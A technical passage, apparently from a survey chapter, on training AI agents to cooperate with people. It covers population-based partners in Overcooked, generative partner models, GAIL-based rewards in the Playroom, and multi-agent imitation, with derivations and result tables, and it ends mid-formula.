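Even in the fruit game, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit in 12% of its games with people. In the remaining games, the average score was 4.7, about the same as when two agents played together. Woodward and colleagues concluded that once the assistant had identified the right fruit, it coordinated as well with people as with agents. They attributed the errors to *co-adaptation*, meaning that the assistant had become used to the habits of the principal it had trained with.

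The comparison makes the assistants look slightly better than they were, because it excludes their failures with people but includes any failures with agents. The averages also imply that people scored only about half a point in the games where the assistant chose the wrong fruit. In roughly one game out of eight, they would have done much better alone.

Training two agents together was also unreliable, with 64% of runs in this experiment collapsing even under the more stable of two algorithms. Agents from different successful runs might not have understood one another. In another of the team's experiments, agents tended to start every game by stepping in the same direction, which varied between training runs. The researchers suggested training the assistant with a population of principals so that it could not rely on one principal's habits.

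### A population of partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested such a population in Overcooked. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play*, has two stages.

First, they trained 32 agents separately through self-play. The agents differed only in the random numbers used to initialise their networks, but this was enough to give them different habits. For instance, two cooks who meet in a narrow passage can both keep left or both keep right, and either habit works well for an agent that only meets copies of itself. The researchers saved three versions, or *checkpoints*, of each agent: one untrained, one that had reached about half of its final score, and one fully trained.

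The learner then practised with all 96 versions. These partners were frozen, so the learner had to adapt to them and could not wait for them to adapt to it. It maximised its average score over the population $P$:

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\mu\in P}V(\pi,\mu).$$

The learner did much better when its training partners included earlier checkpoints. Paired with a cloned human, it delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game with its partner, compared with 4.7 when the learner had trained only with fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the scores were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' networks as well did not improve the full method, although it helped when the earlier checkpoints were missing.

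Training with a larger population improved the learner, but the gain was small beyond 32 agents. When paired with the cloned human, the learner delivered 8.4 soups after training with 4 agents and their checkpoints, 10.6 after training with 32, and 10.8 after training with 128.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, and earned 10 cents for every soup. Unlike in Carroll and colleagues' study, every participant played with every kind of agent. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred.

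People delivered more soups with the population-trained agent than with agents trained by self-play, alongside a cloned human, or in a population of 32 agents learning together (p < 0.001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, although its lead over the clone-trained agent was narrow (p = 0.047). The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p < 0.001), which supports Carroll and colleagues' less certain result.

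People also spent much of their time standing still. The fully trained partners rarely did, but the weaker checkpoints gave the learner practice with less active partners. This may be why leaving out those checkpoints hurt performance with people as well. The population-trained agent also used the two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. This supports the idea that varied partners help even if none imitates a person.

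Human data may still be worth collecting. Strouse and colleagues describe collecting it as onerous and expensive, but they recorded only five games per kitchen, or about 100 minutes of play at the speed used in their human study. They cloned the training partner from half of these recordings, roughly a third as much data per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues used. More data might have produced a better clone, and therefore a stronger competitor. However, their clones performed better than Carroll and colleagues' clones in three kitchens and worse in only two.

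Every agent trained for a billion time steps, so the population of 32 partners and the one learner needed 33 billion. For a game as small as Overcooked, collecting a few more hours of human play could easily have cost less. The trade-off is different in the Playroom, which needed far more recordings.

Populations also become less practical as the number of possible strategies grows. Suppose a game requires ten independent choices, such as which way to turn or which pot to use, each with two reasonable options. This gives 1,024 combinations, and 32 fully trained agents can cover at most about 3% of them. If a learner can respond to each choice separately, it does not need to have met every combination, but nothing guarantees that it will learn to do so. Strouse and colleagues warned that complex games might require an unrealistically large population.

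Their method also needs a known, fixed score. If people care about something the score leaves out, training with partners that maximise the score will not teach the learner to account for it.

### Generating new partners

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to cover more strategies without training an agent for each one. They trained a *generative model*, a network that can produce new partners resembling those in its training data. The data can come from people, artificial agents or both.

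The model has two parts. An *encoder* reads a player's complete game and summarises the style of play as a short list of numbers, $z$. A *decoder* receives $z$ together with what the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action. For a recorded game $\tau$, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \ln p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

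Here, $q$ is the encoder, $p$ is the decoder and $\tau_{<t}$ is what the player has observed and done before choosing action $a_t$. The first term is the cloning loss with the player's style $z$ as an additional input. This lets the decoder imitate a cautious player for one value of $z$ and an impatient player for another, whereas an ordinary clone has to represent everyone with one policy. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a standard normal, so that a randomly chosen $z$ is more likely to correspond to a sensible style.

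At the start of each training episode, the software draws a new $z$, and the decoder plays that partner until the episode ends. The learner therefore meets a wide range of styles, including mixtures of those in the data. If some human recordings are available, the researchers can also continue training the model on them and draw $z$ from near the average human value. This method, which they called *human-adaptive sampling*, moves the generated partners closer to human behaviour while still using artificial agents for most of the data.

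The researchers recruited 80 people to play one-minute games with nine kinds of agents in two difficult kitchens. One was the Counter Circuit, where players could carry ingredients around a central counter or pass them across it. The other was a new kitchen where players could make onion soup or tomato soup. Recognising a partner's plan mattered more there, because one wrong ingredient could spoil the soup.

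In the new kitchen, an agent trained directly with the strongest artificial population scored 64, while one trained with a generative model of the same population scored 88. Human-adaptive sampling gave the best results in both kitchens, beating the best older method by 60% in the Counter Circuit and by 43% in the new kitchen.

A generative model trained only on human recordings improved on an ordinary clone in just one of the two kitchens, perhaps because the researchers had only a few dozen recorded games. The quality of the artificial data also mattered. One of the populations never learned to use tomatoes, and the generative model built from it did not produce partners that used them either. Neither the learner trained with that population nor the one trained with the generative model did well with people in the new kitchen.

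Liang and colleagues also found that training with an ordinary clone was the best of the older methods in the new kitchen. Strouse and colleagues' population-trained agent had beaten a clone-trained agent, but in earlier kitchens that offered fewer strategies, and they had expected populations to have trouble with games that offered more. A population may miss the strategies people use, which a few human recordings can show. The two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that human data becomes more valuable as a task allows more ways of playing.

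### Why a second clone is a poor substitute for people in testing

Testing with people is slow, so many researchers first test their agents with a *held-out clone*, made from recordings that were not used to train the agent's training partner. This way, an agent can't do well merely by memorising the training partner's games. However, the held-out clone still has much in common with the training partner. In Carroll and colleagues' study, both were trained on games by the same group of people, received the same hand-designed description of the kitchen and had the same network design.

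The training clone and the held-out clone are therefore likely to share faults that people don't have. Suppose both always step aside when someone blocks their way. A learner that never gives way will do well with the training clone, so reinforcement learning will strengthen this habit. The learner will also do well with the held-out clone, so the problem will appear only when the learner meets a person who expects it to move.

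For this reason, Liang and colleagues used a held-out clone to judge only the agents trained with artificial populations, not those trained with a clone. To compare all the methods, they had the agents play with people.

Carroll and colleagues' results show a similar bias. Their clone-trained agent had a larger advantage over self-play in tests with the held-out clone than in games with people. The researchers suspected this was partly because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the clone could not do. A test with a held-out clone can thus make clone-trained agents look too good and self-play agents too bad.

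Despite this bias, Strouse and colleagues found that their population-trained agent did better than the clone-trained agent even with a held-out clone as the partner. Two clones can also differ enough to disrupt play. When Carroll and colleagues planned an agent's moves from one clone's predictions and then paired the agent with the other clone, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. A good result with a held-out clone shows that an agent can tolerate such differences, but people differ from clones in more ways than clones differ from one another.

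### Choosing between the options

For tasks without a programmed score, especially those involving language, developers have usually had to start from human recordings. A newer alternative is to prompt a language model, which has already been trained on language, to play the human. Where a reliable score exists, developers can use artificial partners to add variety, and even a few recordings can help bring that variety closer to how people behave.

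| Partner | What it requires | Main limitation | Results with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setter replay | Recordings and an environment that software can reset | Cannot react or give new instructions | Improved the Playhouse agent in 2022 |
| Frozen clone | Recordings and a separate network | Makes mistakes and may rarely give difficult instructions | Similar to replay in live evaluation; better than self-play in Overcooked |
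| One network in both roles | Recordings of both roles | Setter changes as the solver learns, and both share the same mistakes | *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* did not compare it with a separate setter |
| Copy of the learner, or an agent trained alongside it | A programmed score | Agents develop habits that people may not understand | Weak in Overcooked; raised people's scores in the fruit game of Woodward and colleagues |
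| Population with earlier checkpoints | A programmed score and many training runs | May miss strategies in complex tasks | Better than a clone for Strouse and colleagues |
| Generative model | Varied games by people or artificial agents, and a programmed score for the learner | Cannot make up for important strategies missing from the data | Best scores in both kitchens for Liang and colleagues when combined with human data |

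## Rewarding the learner for human-like behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

A solver that turns too far and faces a wall has little to copy, because people were rarely in that position before finishing a task. More recordings may not help, since most would add examples of situations that people normally reach.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a tabletop game in which players steer a peg to hit a ball, gives a recent example. The researchers trained clones on between 80,000 and 5 million time steps of play by an artificial expert. With more data, the clones predicted the expert's moves better, with the share of variation explained rising from 0.44 to 0.67, but at every dataset size they still finished about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert. Another clone, trained on 80,000 time steps of human play, learned to follow the ball but kept ending up along the walls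 of the board, where the human players did not go.

A reward can help in such places because it doesn't require a recording of the right action and only has to be higher in some situations than in others. Suppose the reward is higher when the solver is looking at what people tend to look at after the same instruction. When the solver at the wall tries a few turns, the turns towards the table bring more reward, and reinforcement learning makes those turns more likely.

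*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* illustrates the idea with Go. A clone of a strong player may reach a losing position unlike any in the recorded games. If the software has inferred that the player wants to win, the agent can practise from such positions until it finds out how to win from them, and so learn more about Go than the recordings contain. The Playroom has no winning position, so the team needed another way to derive a reward from recordings.

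### Turning a classifier into a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed using a classifier. Their method, GAIL, trains a discriminator $D$ that takes in a situation $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from a person and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels. The version here is the Playroom team's.)

Write $p(x)$ for how often the situation arises when people play, and $q(x)$ for how often it arises when the learner plays. If the training data contains equal amounts of human and learner behaviour, the discriminator minimises

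$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln D(x)-\sum_x q(x)\ln\big(1-D(x)\big).$$

Each situation contributes its own two terms, so the best output for one situation doesn't depend on the others. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p(x)}{D(x)}=\frac{q(x)}{1-D(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

A situation that is three times as common among people as it is for the learner gets an output of 0.75. The learner's reward is

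$$-\ln\big(1-D(x)\big)=\ln\Big(1+\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big),$$

where the right-hand side holds for the optimal discriminator.

| Discriminator output $D$ | Human frequency ÷ learner frequency | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.303 |

The reward depends only on the ratio of how often people do something to how often the learner does it. Something that people do rarely can still earn a high reward if the learner does it even more rarely.

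Suppose that after an instruction, people spend 60% of their time near the requested object and the learner spends 20%. The reward is then $\ln(1+0.6/0.2)=1.386$ near the object and $\ln(1+0.4/0.8)=0.405$ elsewhere, so reinforcement learning moves the learner towards the object. If the learner then spends 95% of its time there, retraining the discriminator changes the rewards to 0.489 near the object and 2.197 elsewhere, which gives the learner an incentive to move away. The two rewards are equal only when the learner also spends 60% of its time near the object.

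This holds in general. The average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average, so the learner's average reward satisfies

$$\sum_x q(x)\ln\Big(1+\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big)\le\ln\sum_x q(x)\Big(1+\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\Big)\le\ln 2\approx 0.693.$$

Equality holds only if $p(x)/q(x)$ is the same everywhere, which is possible only if the two distributions are identical. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every situation and does no better than chance.

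Real training only approximates this. It alternates between small updates to the discriminator and the policy, so the discriminator is never quite optimal for the current learner. Both networks also have to generalise from a finite number of recordings.

### A reward without a fixed goal

Classical inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator scores higher than any other policy. To check each candidate, the algorithm must find out how well other policies could score under it, which means running reinforcement learning repeatedly. This takes a lot of compute and produces only a reward function, so the developer must still train a policy on it.

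Ho and Ermon proved that if an algorithm infers a reward in this way, without restricting the reward's form, and then trains a policy on it, the policy reaches each situation and takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrator. An algorithm can therefore aim to match those frequencies directly, without inferring a reward first.

The connection makes sense because a policy's total reward is the sum, over every combination of situation and action, of how often it occurs multiplied by its reward. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore earn the same total under any such reward, including the unstated one the person was pursuing. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) accordingly describes GAIL as making behaviour approximately optimal for an unknown reward without trying to recover it.

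Ho and Ermon showed that training against an optimal discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. Exact matching would be useless in practice, because the recordings lack almost every possible view of the Playroom and an agent that matched them exactly could never enter those situations. A neural network discriminator relaxes the requirement because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

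Because of this shortcut, GAIL never produces a stable description of what people want. Its reward depends on how the current learner compares with people, so it changes whenever the learner does. When training succeeds completely, the reward is 0.693 everywhere and contains no information about goals. A developer could not use the final discriminator to train a new agent from scratch. In Go, GAIL would reward positions typical of the recorded expert, with no extra reward for winning.

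### How the Playroom team trained the solver

The Playroom team simplified GAIL by giving the discriminator only situations, without the actions. Cloning already teaches the agent which action a person would choose in a situation, so the reward was meant to bring the agent into the situations people reach. The software cannot observe the full "state" because each player sees only part of the room, so the team instead used short sequences of what the solver had seen and read.

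Training ran as a loop, with all the steps going on at the same time on different machines:

1. In some rooms, two copies of the agent played setter and solver. In others, the solver responded to a replayed human setter.
2. The discriminator scored the solver's recent observations at every step, and the software converted each score into a reward.
3. The discriminator learned from equal batches of human and agent sequences. Recordings of human solvers were its positive examples, and the solver's episodes with both kinds of setter were its negative examples.
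4. The policy learned from the solver's rewards and, in the same update, from cloning on recordings of both roles.

The setter received no reward from the discriminator. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) extends GAIL to several agents, and training the setter with that method is one option for keeping the partner human-like.

The discriminator shared no parameters with the policy. At each moment, it received the image from the solver's viewpoint, the setter's message and the solver's latest word. It combined these with its inputs from roughly the previous second.

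This input is large, and a classifier can separate human from agent sequences using details unrelated to behaviour. The team gave the example of a discriminator that memorises the exact colour of a patch of pixels in one human episode. Such a discriminator would give the agent no reward for finding the right toy, because the patch would be missing from the agent's episode.

The team used two countermeasures. It randomly cropped, rotated, shifted or sheared the images, which leaves their meaning intact but makes individual pixels unreliable cues. It also trained the discriminator to match instructions with images, as it had done with the agent. It gave this matching task full weight and multiplied the loss for telling people from agents by 0.01, so the network's internal features came mostly from learning how words relate to images. Even so, the discriminator sometimes gave low scores to human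 recordings it had not trained on, and the researchers noticed informally that agents trained with such a discriminator tended to perform poorly.

In the reward trace recorded for the episode with the white robot, the reward rose when the solver found the robot and again when it put the robot on the bed. The team then ran the discriminator over the same images, but changed the colour in the instruction to one that no robot in the room had. The discriminator gave little reward, so its output depended on whether the behaviour fitted the request. With either instruction, the reward was high at the beginning, when the solver was waiting for a message and looked much like a person standing still.

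The training also gave little weight to distant rewards. The team discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the agent took 15 steps a second, so a reward one second away counted for $0.9^{15}\approx 21\%$ of its value and a reward two seconds away for about 4%. Human solvers took 28 seconds on average to complete an instruction. Reinforcement learning could teach the solver to turn away from a wall, but the reward for putting a robot on the bed had almost no influence on what the solver did ten seconds earlier. Longer plans had to come from cloning or from a series of smaller rewards.

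### How the setter's mistakes get into the solver's reward

In the Playroom, the discriminator's input includes the setter's instruction, so a setter that asks for the wrong things changes the solver's reward. One can estimate this effect from the formula for the optimal discriminator, although the Playroom team did not do so.

Let $u$ be the instruction together with the room, and $y$ what the solver does in response. The ratio in the reward splits into two factors:

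$$r=\frac{p(u)}{q(u)}\times\frac{p(y\mid u)}{q(y\mid u)},\qquad \text{reward}=\ln(1+r).$$

The setter controls the left-hand factor, which compares how often people give this instruction in such a room with how often setter agents do. The solver controls the right-hand factor, which equals 1 if the solver responds exactly as people do.

Now suppose the setter agent gives some instructions four times as often as people do and others a quarter as often. The table compares a human-like response with a poor one that is ten times as common among agents as among people.

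| Instruction | $D$ for human-like response | Reward for human-like response | Reward for poor response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times too common | 0.2 | 0.223 | 0.025 | 0.198 |
| As common as with people | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.598 |
| Four times too rare | 0.8 | 1.609 | 0.336 | 1.273 |

The solver responds perfectly in all three rows of the second column, but the discriminator's ratings of those responses range from 0.2 to 0.8. The low rating does no harm by itself, because the solver can't choose its instructions and so has no way to earn the higher reward. The solver learns from the difference between a good and a poor response to the *same* instruction, and this difference is about six times smaller for the overused instruction than for the neglected one.

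This partly corrects the setter's bias. If people give both instructions equally often, the solver gets sixteen times as much practice with the overused one. Multiplying the amount of practice by the difference in reward reduces that advantage to a factor of about 2.5, so the solver still learns more about the overused instruction.

Other mistakes are harder to correct:

- **Impossible requests.** People hardly ever ask for a specific toy that isn't there, so $p(u)$ is close to zero and the reward is close to zero whatever the solver does. The episode is wasted. The trace with the altered robot colour fits this prediction.
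- **Requests that the setter never makes.** No reward can help here, because the solver never gets to practise.
- **Wording that gives the setter away.** If the setter agent phrases things in a way that people do not, the discriminator can recognise agent episodes from the text alone. The left-hand factor is then small in every episode, and the solver's behaviour makes little difference to the reward. The same could happen if the setter's avatar moves oddly where the solver can see it.

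Replay reduces all of these problems. When half of the solver's episodes use recorded human setters, the agent data contains equal shares of human and agent instructions. The left-hand factor rises from 0.25 to 0.4 for the overused instruction and falls from 4 to 1.6 for the neglected one. A human-like response then gets a rating between 0.29 and 0.62. Wording also becomes a less reliable clue, because human wording now appears among the negative examples. The team used replay to get training started, but it may also have made the reward fairer.

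These numbers assume an ideal discriminator and treat each episode as a single item. The real discriminator was not ideal, and it processed one second at a time, so instructions that kept the agents busy for longer took up more of its training data. Neither simplification changes the direction of the effect. As long as the discriminator can read the instruction, the partner model's errors will change the solver's reward.

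### What happened without cloning

The team first tried the method on one simple task, putting a named object on the bed. The instructions came from a program, so there was no setter to imitate. They collected 40,498 human episodes, all of them successful, and wrote a second program that checked which object ended up on the bed. They used this check only to test the agents.

GAIL without cloning never improved the agent beyond its random starting point, even with image perturbation and language matching. Cloning alone produced an agent that put things on the bed but seemed to pick them at random. Adding either GAIL or the extra recognition tasks to cloning gave reasonable results, and the recognition tasks helped at least as much as GAIL. Combining all three worked best.

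GAIL alone probably failed for the same reason that human raters could not have trained an agent from scratch. An untrained agent moves so unlike a person that the discriminator can easily tell the two apart. When $D$ is 0.001 in one situation and 0.002 in another, the rewards differ by only 0.001, which gives reinforcement learning almost no signal. A cloned agent already does some things the way people do, so its scores vary more.

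GAIL does not always need this help. Ho and Ermon's agents started from randomly initialised networks and learned to imitate artificial experts in nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a humanoid figure walk. But these agents did not have to learn to recognise toys from images or to read instructions. They also needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would remove the need for much of this practice. The discriminator is still untrained at first, even when the policy is cloned, and *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) examines how to pretrain the policy and the reward together.

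The Playroom team started with an agent trained by behavioural cloning and kept the cloning loss on throughout training, so the reward could refine the agent's behaviour without erasing what it had learned from the recordings.

### How much the reward helped

For the full range of Playroom tasks, the team added one component at a time. Human raters watched each agent respond to recorded setters and judged whether it did what the setter asked, in about 10,000 episodes per agent. The team also used six scripted tests, in which a program gave the instruction and checked the result.

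| Solver | Raters' success rate | Go | Lift | Position | Colour | Existence | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 20.12% | 35% | 13% | 14% | 18% | 59% | 27% |
| + recognition tasks | 37.28% | 47% | 55% | 19% | 43% | 69% | 34% |
| + interactive training with GAIL | 46.80% | 64% | 76% | 32% | 47% | 61% | 32% |
| + setter replay | 57.02% | 69% | 79% | 37% | 57% | 72% | 28% |
| People | Over 90% | 84% | 93% | 65% | 73% | 80% | 85% |

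The recognition tasks brought the largest gain, 17 percentage points. Interactive training with GAIL added about 10 more, and so did replay. The last agent had an advantage in this evaluation because it was both trained and rated with recorded setters. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since with live people as setters it succeeded in 59.01% of episodes and the agents ranked in the same order.

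In the scripted tests, GAIL raised success at going somewhere, lifting something and positioning one object near another by between 13 and 21 points. On the three kinds of question, the changes ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 8. Counting did not improve at any stage after the recognition tasks, and the final agent scored 28% on it, the same as a clone that could not see.

This pattern fits the design of the discriminator. A second of video is enough to show whether the solver is walking towards the right object or staring at a wall. Checking how many balls are in the room requires a record of what the solver saw as it looked around, and most of that falls outside the last second. The discriminator could learn that people often answer "two", but it usually lacked the information to check whether "two" was correct.

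The team also trained agents on between one sixteenth and all of the recordings. Each doubling of the data improved the agents by roughly the same amount, and on the movement tasks this gain was larger with GAIL than without it.

The published error margins understate the uncertainty in the size of the improvement. The team trained each kind of agent only twice and kept the better run, so the margins cover variation between episodes but not between training runs. The agents also differed in small ways besides the component under test. For instance, the GAIL agents acted 15 times a second, while those trained without GAIL acted 30 times a second because cloning worked better for them at that rate.

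A more serious problem is that the team introduced the reward together with the partner model, which makes it hard to tell whether the reward works. Between the second and third rows of the table, the solver gained a setter agent that made up new instructions, practice in situations of its own making, and a reward for human-like behaviour. Any of these could account for part of the improvement. The team could have separated them by training a solver with the GAIL reward and recorded setters only. Its software could run this condition, but none of the agents in the main comparison used it.

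In the bed test, which had no partner model, adding GAIL to cloning and the recognition tasks still improved the agent. The reward can therefore help without a setter agent, at least in one simple task with successful demonstrations. It is still unknown how much of the 10 points in the full Playroom came from the reward.

### Being human-like and being successful

One objection to the whole approach is that an agent can resemble people without succeeding. The reward encourages success only because people in the recordings usually succeeded.

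Raters judged 93.27% of the human instruction-following episodes successful. If a discriminator could tell success from failure and nothing else, then by a rough calculation a solver that succeeds 57% of the time would earn $\ln(1+0.9327/0.57)=0.97$ for a success and 0.15 for a failure, which is a strong incentive to succeed.

A solver that succeeds 99% of the time receives a reward of 0.66 for each success and 2.05 for each failure. It fails less often than people do, so the reward encourages it to fail more often. The two rewards are equal when the solver succeeds as often as people do.

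The objection was therefore not urgent in 2020, when the best agent scored more than 30 points below people, but it becomes more important as agents approach human performance. Developers can postpone the problem by keeping only successful demonstrations, as the team did for the bed test. The solver then gets almost no reward for failing, however skilled it is. But the discriminator would still penalise a solver for being quicker or more careful than the people in the recordings, and somebody has to judge which recordings were successful. The Playroom team regarded human feedback as the way to get past human errors.

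The reward may also favour resemblances that don't matter. A solver that waits quietly for its instruction earns reward at every step for looking like a waiting person. This is harmless before the instruction arrives. Afterwards, the discriminator can recognise that the solver has waited too long only if it has learned how long people normally wait, which is difficult with a one-second window.

### The 2021 agent, which did without the reward

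The Playhouse agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* learned only from recordings of human solvers, through cloning and a task that involved matching images with text. The abstract gives its success rate as 75%, but the results section reports that it succeeded in over 70% of interactions, which was 75% of the human rate. If the results section is right, people succeeded about 93% of the time, much as they had in the Playroom.

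Either figure is well above the 59% of 2020, which might suggest that the reward had been unnecessary. However, almost everything else had changed too:

- **Data.** Each episode had about four instructions. The recordings contained 778,808 different ones, more than twice as many as the Playroom data.
- **Vision and language.** The network divided each image into 432 regions instead of 30 and used a vocabulary of 4,000 word fragments instead of about 550 words.
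- **Control.** The agent took in a new observation only 3.75 times a second and planned eight movements at a time.
- **Environment and judges.** The agent acted in the larger Playhouse, and the people who gave the instructions also judged the results. In 2020, separate raters had done this from recordings.

When the team tested several of these changes, removing the matching task, reducing image detail or going back to one movement at a time each made the agent worse. The researchers weren't sure why planning several movements helped, but suggested that it made successive observations easier to tell apart, let the software vary the training examples, or let the agent learn reusable sequences of movements. Planning several movements also reduced the number of times the agent had to react to its own last position, from about 420 to 105 in a typical 28-second task. That would give errors fewer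 chances to compound, though the team did not test this.

The 2021 agent did 20% better on average in the scripted tests than the 2020 agent trained with cloning and recognition tasks, when both learned from the old Playroom recordings. The older agent averaged 44.5% over the six tests. If "20%" means a fifth more, the new agent averaged about 53%, close to the 52% of the 2020 agent with interactive GAIL and below the 57% of the agent that also had replay. If it means 20 percentage points, the new agent averaged about 64%, more than both.

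So a better-designed clone gained at least about as much as GAIL had, without any practice and without the list of visible objects that the simulator had given the 2020 agents during training. This gives a developer with limited time good reason to improve the network before adding reinforcement learning.

It is a weaker argument against the reward itself, because nobody reported adding GAIL to the improved network, and the two gains might add up or overlap. The team presented its choice as a way to simplify training, not as a judgment of GAIL, and left learning from rewards to future work. It also said that training a setter was an unexplored direction for the new agent, and that it was unclear how to benefit from two agents practising together when their roles differ and there is no reward.

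### When practice can replace recordings

In experiments since 2016, cloning and GAIL have each done better on some tasks. With enough demonstrations, cloning did reasonably well on several of Ho and Ermon's simulated walkers. On the humanoid, however, it never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. On Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL.

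Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, offer a partial explanation. They analysed an algorithm that, like GAIL, searches for a reward that separates the expert from the learner, but which also learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. They compared the number of recorded episodes it needs with the number that cloning needs. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the upper bounds are

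$$\text{cloning: }\frac{\sigma_E^2\ln|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{adversarial imitation: }\frac{\sigma_E^2\ln|\mathcal R|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept and $\sigma_E^2$ is how much the expert's total reward varies between episodes. The formulas differ only in one quantity, which is the number of candidate policies $|\Pi|$ for cloning and the number of candidate rewards $|\mathcal R|$ for adversarial imitation. With a million candidate policies and a thousand candidate rewards, adversarial imitation needs half as many recordings as cloning.

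Unlike cloning, adversarial imitation also needs practice, and the amount grows with the complexity of the environment. Cloning is therefore the better choice when the expert follows a simple, predictable rule in a complicated environment. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of recordings that cloning needs also grows more slowly, with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Adversarial imitation has the advantage when the expert's goal is easier to describe than the expert's behaviour.

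"Lift the blue keyboard" seems to be a case of this kind. The goal takes a few words to state, while the movements depend on the shape of the room, the furniture and where the solver is standing. But a discriminator that processes a second of video could represent an enormous number of rewards, most of them about irrelevant pixels. Perturbing the images and matching them with language made many of those rewards harder to learn. These measures made $|\mathcal R|$ smaller in the formula, which may be why the team found them necessary.

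The bounds assume that the expert's policy and true reward are among the candidates. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the assumption about the expert's policy impractical and studies learners that cannot reproduce everything the expert does. The Playroom agent was such a learner because its vocabulary was small.

The analysis by Li and colleagues also requires the learner to practise in the environment where the expert was recorded. A solver that practises with a setter agent meets this condition only to the extent that the setter agent behaves like a person.

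## Training the partner model so that it stays human-like

In the Playroom, only the solver received a reward from the discriminator. The setter learned by cloning alone, and about three in ten of the coloured objects that the strongest agent named were not in the room. Making the solver more human-like does not correct this, so developers also have to train the partner.

Researchers can reward both players for behaving like people, infer what a person wants and have the partner plan to achieve it, or let the partner pursue a score while penalising it for departing from a model that imitates human behaviour.

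### Imitating both players at once

GAIL can train a setter in the same way as a solver. A setter with its own discriminator would get a lower reward for an instruction it overuses than for one it underuses. Unlike the solver, the setter can choose the instruction, so reinforcement learning would move its instruction frequencies towards those of humans.

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* extends this to any number of players. Each player $i$ has a policy $\pi_i$ and a discriminator $D_i$, whose output is high for demonstrated behaviour. (The paper uses the opposite labels.) The objective is

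$$\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N}\;\max_{D_1,\dots,D_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\ln D_i(s,a_i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agents}}\big[\ln\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Training starts from cloned policies. All the agents then act together, and training alternates between updating the discriminators and the policies, as in single-agent GAIL. A separate network estimates how much reward each player can expect, and each policy takes a small step towards actions that brought more than estimated. This network also receives the other players' actions, which makes its estimates less noisy.

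If the players share a goal, a single discriminator can judge them together and give them all the same reward.

Ideally, the algorithm would test each agent with the original demonstrators as its partners, but they are not available during training, so it compares episodes played entirely by agents with episodes played entirely by demonstrators. Both methods lead to the same solution if training succeeds completely. Until then, every agent learns with partners that are still making mistakes.

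The researchers tested the method on two cooperative tasks in a simple simulated world. In the communication task, a speaker that could not move had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. In the navigation task, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. The table shows average rewards after training on 200 demonstrations. Values closer to zero are better.

| Players | Communication | Navigation |
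|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −6.22 | −13.50 |
| Trained together, shared discriminator | −7.11 | −23.10 |
| Trained together, separate discriminators | −8.06 | −25.61 |
| Each trained by GAIL with cloned partners | −11.06 | −39.21 |
| Clones | −13.25 | −43.10 |
| Random | −62.49 | −128.13 |

The fourth row is the most useful comparison because those agents also learned from a discriminator but practised with clones that did not improve. Training all the agents together was clearly better, but in navigation its advantage fell from 16 points to about 3.5 with 400 demonstrations, so some of the benefit came from making better use of scarce data.

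The demonstrators in these two tasks were programs that followed a fixed rule. People are much less consistent, and this turned out to matter.

### Keeping the human policy varied

*Co-GAIL* (Wang, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2021) trained a human policy and a robot policy together on recordings of two people. In one task, a person hands an object to a robot, and the handover can happen anywhere between them. If the human policy always offers the object in the same place, the robot only has to learn to take it there. The pair can then succeed almost every time, even though the robot is unprepared for anyone who prefers a different spot.

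To prevent this, the researchers added a strategy code $z$, made up of two numbers between −1 and 1. Both policies receive the code as an input, so different codes can produce different ways of doing the task. A recognition network $\psi$ estimates the code from the recent situations and the human's last action. Besides the GAIL objective, training minimises

$$c_1\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\psi(h)-z\rVert\;+\;c_2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\pi^H(s,\psi(h))-a^H\rVert,$$

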